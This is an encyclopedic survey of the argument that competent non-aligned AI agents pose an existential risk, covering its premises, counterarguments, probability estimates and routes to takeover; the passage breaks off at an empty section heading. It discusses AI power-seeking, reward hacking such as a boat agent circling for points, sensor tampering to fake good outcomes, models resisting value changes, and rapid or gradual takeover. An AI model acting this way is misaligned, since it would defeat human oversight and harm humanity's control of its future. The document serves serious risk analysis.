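# The argument for AI existential risk from competent non-aligned agents

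## What the argument claims and where it comes from

The argument from competent non-aligned agents is a common argument that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Its premises are that humanity will build AI systems more capable than any person, that some of them will pursue goals, and that the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad for people as extinction. The conclusion is that these systems will probably bring those outcomes about, because they will be so capable.

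Writers on the subject call such a threat an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's influence over its future. The definition therefore includes a future where people survive but can never again decide anything important.

AI Impacts' wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* gives a short, explicit version of the argument. Its primary author is Katja Grace, who founded the research group to forecast the effects of advanced AI. She and her coauthors, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, call the argument "suggestive but not watertight".

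### Versions of the argument

The outline goes back to 31 August 2022, when Grace (2022) published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She put together a "basic case" from conversations among people who work on AI risk, and the rest of the post discusses gaps in that case. She described the post as a step toward wiki pages about the arguments and their counterarguments. She considered existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

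*Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a wiki draft by AI Impacts, followed. It was last edited on 26 September 2023 and has the same three premises as the later page. By 2024, "non-aligned" had replaced "malign" in the title. The newer word suits the argument better because the premises don't require a hostile system, only one whose goals happen to conflict with human welfare. Grace last edited the "non-aligned" page on 26 September 2024, and it is still marked as incomplete.

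*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), published on 13 August 2024, lists this argument first. It shortens each argument to a few lines and lets readers vote on it. According to a note in the AI Impacts wiki's copy, *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, some of the arguments describe the same path to the same catastrophe and differ only in the concepts they use. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, a companion wiki page from July 2024, rates this argument the most suggestive of those for AI agents taking control. It adds that the burden of proof is high because the destruction of everything is a very implausible event.

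Grace's newest restatement of the argument, in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (April 2026), is three lines long: people will make AI that does everything better than humans, they will make it into independent agents, and they will not make those agents want the right things.

### Who endorses it

The wiki names four people who "probably" endorse the argument and quotes each. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, wrote in 2021 that a compromise between an AI system that wants paperclips and a humanity that wants to flourish may be nearly all paperclips if the system is far more competent. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2023 of a society that AI advisers and employees effectively run, while humans rubber-stamp decisions they do not understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,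 stressed in 2024 that the danger comes from AI that steers the world successfully, not from AI that tries to help and blunders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes the first superintelligent system acquiring resources without limit, which could quickly lead to human extinction.

These attributions are inferences from quotations, and the wiki presents them as such. Young is, on average, 80% confident that each person would endorse the use of their quotation. If the four attributions are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 41% (0.8⁴). In the blog version, Grace and Young wrote only that the four had "favorably discussed" the argument.

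In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if development goes on as fast as possible. In a podcast a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go full speed without precautions that would slow them down. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin,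 2026). His forecasts are good evidence of what he believes, but they do not by themselves support any particular premise of the argument.

### Assumptions, premises and conclusion

In the wiki, "superhuman AI" means AI that is at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and substantially better at some. A program that is better than people only at chess does not qualify.

A system is goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. It does not need a consistent utility function, meaning one numerical scale of outcomes that all its choices serve to maximise. Humans are goal-directed in the sense the argument needs, although they have no such function. In the Allais paradox, many people make pairs of choices between lotteries that no such scale can explain, yet on the whole they still bring about certain outcomes across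 many situations.

Goals are non-aligned if fulfilling them conflicts with human welfare or values. An outcome is extinction-level bad if it is about as bad, by human standards, as human extinction.

The argument starts from two assumptions:

- Superhuman AI: humanity will develop it at some point. The wiki gives no date.
- Inaction: nobody will take further special action to reduce the existential risk from it.

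Three premises follow.

- I. If humanity develops superhuman AI, at least some of the systems are likely to be goal-directed.
- II. If humanity builds goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
- III. If most superhuman AI systems have bad goals, then the future is very likely to be bad.

The conclusion is that creating superhuman AI is likely, by default, to lead to a future about as bad as extinction. Grace and her co-authors support premises I and II mainly by appealing to the economics and training of AI. They support premise III by describing two ways AI could gain control, one rapid and one gradual.

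### A default and a forecast

Grace and her co-authors make the inaction assumption because they want the argument to inform decisions about how much effort to spend on the problem. They say outright that they do not consider such efforts unlikely, so the assumption is not a pessimistic forecast. Similarly, an engineer might estimate flood damage without a levee to help decide whether to build one.

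The four-line summary on the AI Impacts blog has no such assumption. Its first line is that humans will build AI agents, and its second is that they "won't figure out" how to give the agents goals compatible with human welfare and human values. The remaining lines are that the agents will be highly competent and so gain the power to achieve their goals, and that AI systems will then control most of the future and direct it against long-run human welfare or human values. The second line is a forecast about whether research will succeed. Grace's 2026 restatement is also a forecast: "We are not going to make those AI agents want the right things."

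A reader can consistently accept the wiki's version and reject the summary's. They might think that AI would turn out badly if nobody worked on the problem, but that people will work on it and succeed. If researchers find a reliable way to set an AI system's goals, the summary's second line is false, but the wiki's premise II could still be true as a description of what would have happened without their work.

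The wiki version is somewhat vague as a result. It assumes no "further special action", so the default includes work that people have already done and shifts as that work accumulates. It also doesn't define "special". A company that trains its AI system to follow instructions because customers want this is doing ordinary product development, but the training may also reduce existential risk. Whether that training counts as special action affects how bad the default looks.

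The two versions also differ in severity. The wiki describes an outcome as bad as extinction, while the summary refers only to a future "at odds with" human welfare or values, which could include much milder outcomes.

### From "some" systems to "most" systems

Premises I and II together yield some superhuman systems with bad goals. Premise III applies only if most superhuman systems have them.

Suppose there are 100 superhuman systems. Ten are goal-directed, and 8 of those 10 have extinction-level bad goals. Premise I holds because some systems are goal-directed, and premise II holds because a goal-directed system probably has bad goals. But only 8 of the 100 systems have bad goals, so the condition in premise III isn't met and the argument supports no conclusion about the future. If the share of bad goals among goal-directed systems stays at 80%, at least 63 of the 100 would have to be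 goal-directed before premise III applied.

Grace's 2022 wording does not have this gap, because its premise III began with "most goal-directed" systems, and 8 out of 10 meets that condition. But this wording makes premise III much harder to defend. In the example, the 8 systems would have to be very likely to take control of the future from humans even though 92 others exist. Of those 92, 90 have no goals to pursue, so people could presumably use them as tools for research, monitoring and defence. Premise III is easier to believe in the wiki wording because it applies only after much more has gone wrong.

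Premise I also changed, from Grace's 2022 claim that "any given system" is likely to be goal-directed to the wiki's claim that "at least some" systems will be. Each change made one premise easier to accept, but together they mean the premises no longer connect. This would still be true if only premise I were changed back. If 60 of 100 systems are goal-directed and 60% of those have bad goals, then 36 of the 100 are goal-directed with bad goals, which is less than half.

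Another way around the problem is to measure how much power the systems hold instead of counting them. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, presents a longer argument with six premises. One premise, reproduced in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that some of the power-seeking by misaligned systems "will scale (in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers humanity. This could be true even if only a minority of systems were misaligned. Grace suggested a related measure in an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini for *Future Matters*, a newsletter on existential risk. She proposed asking what fraction of the new cognitive labor supplied by AI will pursue goals, and what fraction of that will pursue goals humans would prefer to avoid. Ten goal-directed systems out of 100 are a far more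 serious concern if they do 70% of the total work than if they do 2%.

The endorsers the wiki cites differ on whether the argument needs "most" AI systems to be misaligned or only "some". Bostrom's passage concerns a single system, the first superintelligence, so "some" is enough for his version. Cotra describes misaligned AI throughout business, government and the military, which is close to the "most" in premise III.

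### A quantitative question

The wiki lists seven counterarguments, and the first is that the argument's success is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". Whether it succeeds depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals lie from human goals, how much smarter it is than everyone else, how easily it can cause destruction, and how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a problem. Rewording the premises does not settle these questions. In the interview, Grace said that the argument needs to be more quantitative "in almost every part of it", and that as it stands it does not imply a risk of 100%.

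"Likely", "probably" and "very likely" are rough probabilities, and they multiply. If "likely" and "probably" each mean 0.7 and "very likely" means 0.9, the product is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.44. So even if the gap between "some" and "most" is closed, all three premises can be true while a very bad future is still less likely than not. Grace and her co-authors end more cautiously than their stated conclusion. They give each premise "substantial probability" and therefore the whole argument "non-negligible probability".

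The calculation is clearer with the steps written out. Take both assumptions as given. Let G be the event that some superhuman systems are goal-directed, B the event that those systems have extinction-level bad goals, and C the event that they take control of the future. Then

P(G and B and C) = P(G) × P(B given G) × P(C given G and B).

The numbers below are illustrations. Nobody has measured them.

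| Inputs | P(G) | P(B given G) | P(C given G and B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Each high input is at most four times its low counterpart, but the products differ by a factor of almost 29. Two people who differ moderately on each step can therefore arrive at risk estimates of 2% and 58% without either making a mistake in reasoning.

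The second and third factors have to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. Judging premise III means imagining that goal-directed superhuman systems already exist and have bad goals, then asking how likely they are to take control. Multiplying probabilities judged separately from today's standpoint gives a wrong answer whenever the steps share a cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. In the hard case, bad goals and loss of control each independently have a 0.9 chance, and in the easy case each has a 0.1 chance. Averaged over both cases, each has a 0.5 chance, and multiplying these gives 0.25. But the chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. If bad goals appear, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of losing control rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

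Yudkowsky counts this among the errors in what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his example, the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver multiplied the probabilities of Trump clearing a series of hurdles and got a very small number. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later hurdles using his original picture of Trump, rather than the one he would have had after seeing Trump clear the earlier hurdles.

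The dependence can also lower the result. If premise I seems nearly certain only because "goal-directed" includes very mild cases, then many of the worlds where it holds contain only mild cases, and bad goals and loss of control are less likely in those worlds. Anyone estimating the probabilities has to use the same meaning of "goal-directed" throughout.

The product covers one route to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that in such calculations the multiplication rule does not require the steps to be independent, but the total risk is the probability of an existential outcome through the specified catastrophe plus the probability of one without it. The second term can be omitted only if it is assumed to be zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two products, one for each of two paths from an AI takeover to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even the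 0.02 in the first row is a lower bound on AI risk under its assumptions, because people might also use AI to develop other catastrophic technologies.

Some people have put their own numbers on the argument. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities he gave his six premises and got about 5% by 2070. Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that her usual figure for doom from AI of any kind was 7%, which she got by putting numbers on parts of the arguments and combining them. Both forecasts are for a world where people may well act against the risk, so neither estimates the wiki's default.

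## Would advanced AI pursue goals, and would the goals be bad?

Premise I is easy to satisfy, since developers already build AI agents that are goal-directed in the wiki's sense. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes the usual design, in which a person types in an objective, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. The dispute is over how strongly superhuman systems would pursue their goals, which premise II depends on.

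### Why AI systems might have goals

One reason to expect advanced AI to have goals is economic. An AI system without goals can do much of the same thinking as one with goals, but a person has to look at the objective, decide what needs doing and ask for each piece. A goal-directed system does that planning too. AI Impacts expects people to think goal-directed systems are advantageous more often than they are, and to think so even of systems that pose an existential risk. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) cites Eric Drexler, who thinks developers can and should build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. Even if Drexler is right, premise I requires only that some developers build AI with goals.

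Goals might also arise without anyone intending them. Developers train a modern AI system by running it on tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it to score better, rather than by writing the rules it acts on. Pursuing a goal is a good way to score well on a long, complicated task, so training may produce systems that pursue goals. Grace guessed in 2022 that training more naturally produced something like a large bundle of reflexes, but added that the systems of the time were not the concern.

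The remaining support comes from coherence arguments. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. If it starts with a banana, it will pay a cent to swap the banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for a banana. It then has a banana again but is three cents poorer. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent, and so to behave more like something that maximises a utility function.

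AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that coherence arguments imply some pressure toward coherence, but not that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues, against the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that this pressure exists. A difficulty for her side is that any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else, so even a rock counts as coherent by that standard. The argument requires consistent preferences about the state of the world, which is a much stronger condition.

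The pressure might not even push in a steady direction. In 2022 Grace imagined an agent with these preferences:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. It corrects this by lowering oranges to the same value as pears, which gives:

apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

The new preferences are as circular as the old ones. Grace thought failed repairs like this were probably rarer than successful ones, but she did not know. Some systems would never attempt a repair. For example, a house-tidying robot that ran on thousands of if-then rules would have no rule for examining its own preferences.

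### Horses and thermostats

The wiki's fourth counterargument is that an agent can be usefully goal-directed without pursuing its goals zealously. Horses have goals in a weak sense, and a horse that relentlessly optimised for something would plausibly be less useful to its owner.

Grace's 2022 post describes a spectrum of goal-directedness. It starts with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and one that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Only systems toward that end of the spectrum have reason to control everything that might affect their goal. The far end is a system that fully maximises a utility function, which no physical system does because it takes too much computation.

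Grace argued that customers would not want AI systems very far along the spectrum of agency. If a zealous system does damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, its owner will see small cases of this long before any catastrophe, and will pay for a milder system instead. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace still expected AI systems to have more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the owner.

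Defenders of the argument reply that the risk depends on how difficult the task is. A self-driving car can cross town by familiar means, but nobody knows how to prevent all disease, so a system that could reliably do it would have to find new methods. Many effective methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. For example, an election is harder to win when the opponent has an equally good AI strategist. Owners would correct the damage they noticed, but they may miss some, and safety methods that work up to one level of capability may fail suddenly at the next.

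The reply shows that very capable systems will use unfamiliar methods, but not that they will have zeal. A program can find a proof that no mathematician has thought of and then stop. Bales and colleagues point out that it could also use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing. Whether it would try depends on how much it would sacrifice for a proof, which the difficulty of the theorem does not determine.

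### Experiments on coherence

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They varied the order of the options, repeated the questions, and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

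These results concern stated preferences. A model that had only learned which outcomes people tend to call better would also rank them consistently, and the test did not require models to work toward any outcome.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

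A model's error consists of bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent. A model that competently pursues a wrong goal should score near 0.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family were tested on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

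Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.15, but incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that faulty training objectives did not contribute meaningfully to the errors. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing, which is the situation Premise II is largely about.

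The two results are compatible, since people can have settled preferences and still do badly on a long project. Neither experiment tested whether a model keeps a single aim across many unrelated tasks, which is what a lasting goal would involve.

### Why the goals might be bad

Nobody has a full description of what any person wants, let alone humanity, or a practical way to produce one. AI Impacts infers that acceptable goals are hard to find. Some goals would keep a system's behavior within narrow limits, but AI Impacts expects these to have little commercial value.

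Harmful goals that make money are much easier to find. The wiki's example is an AI system whose only objective is to "increase company.com revenue". The company might profit for a while, but the system would become dangerous if it kept gathering resources and power and obeyed only the laws it could not yet get away with breaking.

A developer with a good goal in mind may still fail to instil it. Sometimes the training reward is wrong. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In other cases the reward is fine, but the system learns something that coincides with it only during training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored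 the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but notes that many examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the disregard for humanity that a catastrophe would require.

Some evidence suggests that developers can shift a model's values in a chosen direction. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly from US census profiles and trained a model to match its preferences. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. But this study again measured answers to questions, and political balance is a modest target compared with goals that would be safe in a superhuman agent.

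Even if one developer succeeded, others could build systems with different goals. According to the wiki, the more successful systems will spread, and these need not be the safer ones. A small advantage is enough to make harmful systems common. If 1 system in 100 has a harmful goal, and such systems multiply 10% faster each month than the rest, they make up half the population after about four years. If customers avoid harmful systems, the share of those systems shrinks instead.

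### How close is close enough?

The fifth counterargument is that an AI system's values may differ from a given person's by no more than other people's values do, and a future shaped by another person's values would not usually count as a catastrophe. Grace adds that incentives can keep agents with a wider range of values in line, as when malicious people behave well because it is in their interest. She thinks this range is probably narrower for very capable systems.

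Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If a description of human values left out boredom, the best possible future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is plainly wrong, yet image generators almost never omit the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory can leave out a whole component, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors.

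Some small errors in an AI system's values do little harm. Let U be the true value of each possible outcome and U′ the value the system has learned, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The system picks the outcome with the highest U′, so its choice scores at least as high on U′ as the truly best outcome. The true value of its choice is therefore at most 2ε below the best possible. On a scale of 0 to 100, errors of up to 1 point lose at most 2 points.

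Defenders of the argument are concerned about a different error, in which U′ is almost right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few. Suppose people rate outcomes by what their sensors show them. They would give the same rating to a world where things are fine and one where an AI system has tampered with the sensors to make things look fine, so training on their ratings cannot teach a system the difference. The world with the tampered sensors might score 100 on U′ and 0 on U, and a system that searches for high U′ scores will tend to find it.

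They also think the comparison with faces does not hold for superhuman work. An image generator imitates existing faces, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. Developers would have to search for whatever scores highest, and the image that scores highest with a face detector does not look like a face. The more training relies on search rather than imitation, the more the comparison supports Grace's opponents over Grace.

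A reader of AI Impacts' list on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, objected that the argument was more compelling when natural language understanding seemed hard. Models now learn about human motives from human writing, and companies turn them into assistants. This weakens one support for premise II, since a developer may no longer need to write human values down. But a system could understand human values without acting on them, just as con artists often understand their victims very well and still cheat them.

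Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the same model's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. A model's account of its values is therefore weak evidence of how it will answer other questions, and even weaker evidence of what it would do with real power.

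Grace's other objection is that AI systems with short-term goals may have little reason to accumulate resources. Someone who cares mostly about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game gathering resources for better chess. People rarely plan a century ahead, so demand for AI systems that do may be limited. The reply is that goals spanning a few years are dangerous enough if a system could take over within a year.

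### Instrumental convergence

Much of premise II depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In Grace's example of how this creates conflict, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there is too little energy for both projects, the two people compete for it.

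Thorstad objects that Bostrom's formulation combines separate claims. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it achieve its goal, and an agent that pursues some power may not go so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this alone would give it no reason to accept humanity's ruin for the sake of more tea drinking.

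Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the claim mathematically in 2021. If an agent can end up in any of ten states and only one of them is being switched off, a state picked at random as its favorite will be "off" one time in ten. Their theorems generalize this count. Under certain conditions, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favor keeping more options open as favor keeping fewer.

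Thorstad replies that shuffling rewards is a poor way to learn what values training produces. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his options also include blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling his values favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He also imagines "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards favor going there. But a sophisticated agent would presumably treat all those states as much the same, so the number of states would be a poor guide to its behavior.

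A similar objection applies to one sceptical argument, because training does not pick at random from all possible dynamical systems. Hägele and colleagues doubt that AI systems will become optimisers without considerable effort, partly because systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of that set.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* also assumes random desires, and supports only part of Bostrom's list. Gallow found that rational agents lean toward leaving less to chance, preserving their desires and keeping more choices for later, but found no such tendency for the other items. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the preservation of goals, and argues that abandoning a goal does not in itself count as failing to take the means it requires.

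In Mazeika and colleagues' data on models' stated preferences, larger models generally ranked outcomes lower when those outcomes gave an AI coercive power, with some exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, though the researchers saw no sign that models actively resist such changes. These stated preferences are better evidence that AIs would want to keep their goals than that they would want coercive power.

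Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility but has unknown goals, and treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes or of probabilities over outcomes. Under several precise versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But no such ranking of options by power covers every choice. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

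| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent chooses A and the other chooses B, so nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

Near-absolute power is different because it would let an agent bring about almost any outcome, which is useful whatever the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may predict little if even the strongest agents have no realistic chance of getting that power and trying to get it is very risky.

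Grace made a similar point about her own goals. She would like some good romance, and control of the universe might help if she could get it without effort, but getting it would be so hard that the idea is laughable. She agrees that a takeover would probably be easier for AI systems, and asks whether it would be so much easier that it became their best option.

Whether an AI system would do better by attempting a takeover depends on its chance of success and on how much it can get without one. Let 1 be the value to the system of getting everything it wants, and 0 the value of a failed attempt. If it can get q by working within existing institutions, and an attempt would succeed with probability p, then attempting is better for it only if p is greater than q. A system that already gets 90% of what it wants needs a better than 90% chance of success, while a system that gets 1% needs only slightly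 more than 1%. q is high when the goal is easy to satisfy, but can be low for a goal such as ever-growing revenue. A goal that is harmless in a weak system may therefore be catastrophic in one that expects to succeed.

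## Would such systems take control from humans?

An AI system would gain from attempting a takeover only if the attempt had a good enough chance of success. According to premise III, if most superhuman systems have bad goals, that chance is very high. AI Impacts describes two routes to control. One system might destroy humanity quickly, or many systems might gradually acquire most of the world's power and resources. Humans could lose control even if no AI system got what it wanted in the end. Systems with conflicting goals could take control from people, fight over it, and produce a future that nobody wanted.

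### Rapid destruction

To take control rapidly, an AI system would need a motive and a means. Its motive would be that people would oppose its goals and so threaten its plans. Its means could be capabilities radically greater than those of all humanity, or a highly destructive technology that a mind only slightly better than a human one could discover, though nobody knows whether such a technology exists.

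The system would also have to keep running without people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the checkpoints argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In this argument, before AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would need people as people need plants for oxygen.

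Swoboda and colleagues reply that relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could make money on financial markets and manipulate public opinion to get what it needs. But they use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. The wiki's definition of superhuman AI is less demanding, so the reply covers only the most capable of the systems in premise III. Money also buys chips only while somebody is making them, so a system that wanted to outlive humanity would first need a largely automated economy.

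A system might become capable enough through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the same again. Grace points out that feedback loops run at very different speeds. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this has not led to an explosion. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop:

| Time for each generation, compared with the one before | Time for ten generations |
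|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 years |
| 10% shorter | 6.5 years |
| 10% longer | 16 years |

AI could be doing much of the research in all three cases. In the last one, the difficulty of the remaining problems grows faster than AI's help does.

Some evidence about this loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and studied research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence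 METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubling of speed is good evidence that the loop exists, but which row of the table applies depends on whether each speed-up brings the next one sooner. Lifland and colleagues expect it will. They all now forecast that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will be good enough in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

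### Gradual loss of control

On the gradual route, AI systems gain power and resources faster than people do and decide for themselves how to use them, and people fail to reverse the trend while they still can. This route does not require an intelligence explosion or a terrible weapon.

Humans might fail to prevent a loss of control because they do not notice it. Even if AI systems obeyed every law that anyone checks and people still owned the whole economy on paper, people could find it harder and harder to get the results they want. Skeptics answer that this already describes modern life to some extent. Large companies often trick their customers, they say, but those customers are still much better off than people in the Stone Age. Defenders of the argument reply that pursuing a stand-in for human welfare, such as sales, can help people up to a point and harm them beyond it.

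### Humans with AI tools

AI Impacts objects that an AI system would compete with humans using the best available technology, including other AI, rather than with unaided humans. In Grace's example, an AI agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a 2022 artist using an image generator. She argues that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to stop, for instance by subsidizing human involvement, though she does not conclude that people would stay ahead.

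An agent would keep some advantages over a person with equivalent tools. It has the final goal in view at every step, while a tool handles only its own part of the job. It also switches between its abilities more easily. For example, someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it all day, while someone with a calculator has to take it out each time. Grace thinks this delay matters little for large decisions, because using a calculator adds only a few seconds to weeks of deliberation.

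The delay matters more as AI gets faster. If an AI system finishes a job in an hour and a person then spends an hour checking it, the check doubles the total time. If the system needs only six minutes, the same check makes the job take 11 times as long. A commenter on Grace's post predicted that humans would become a "third wheel" for this reason. People could keep up by having another AI system do the checking, but they would then have to trust that system.

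Such trust is difficult if Premise III is true, because most superhuman systems, including most of those that people used as helpers, would then have bad goals. The objection is therefore strongest if people can rely on tools that have no goals of their own, or on weaker systems that they understand well.

### Room for improvement

Superhuman AI can be much better than people only at tasks with headroom, meaning room to improve on human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a careful person already plays perfectly. Fork design has a little. If today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, even the best possible designer could improve them by only about 5%.

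Some difficult tasks also leave little room for better performance. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If forecast errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Plans that depend on how millions of people will react may have a similar limit.

Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom above human performance overall. She expects it where thinking time is the bottleneck and where humans use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic. Chess had a lot of headroom, since computers kept improving after they reached world-champion level in 1997. She also expects it in contests, where a player only has to be better than the opponent and even a small edge can be decisive. For example, a side that wins 55% of independent encounters will win a best-of-101 series about 84% of the time.

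Both sides in a contest can use AI. Grace imagines highly capable virtual prosecutors facing equally capable virtual defense attorneys, with the same verdicts as before. Defenders of the argument reply that most tasks are irrelevant, because AI only needs to be better at taking over the world than people are at preventing it. That is the right comparison, but examples such as forks and chess are poor evidence for either side.

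### Tests on real and artificial work

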